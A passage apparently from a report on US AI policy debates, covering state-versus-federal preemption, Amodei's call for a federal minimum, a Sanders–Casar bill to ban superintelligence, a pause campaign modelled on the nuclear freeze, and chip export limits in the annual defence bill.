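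The dispute over state laws could delay everything else. Technology companies want one national standard because complying with different definitions and duties in each state is expensive, particularly for small firms. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes a separate proposal to suspend some state powers for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

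Others want Congress to go much further than Amodei does. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A new group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier development. Its director argues that a pause would give Congress time to write a good law.

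Limits on chip exports had better short-term prospects than any of these. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding them to the annual defence bill, which Congress was due to finish before the new members arrived. The limits might slow Chinese developers, but they would not require any American company to wait.
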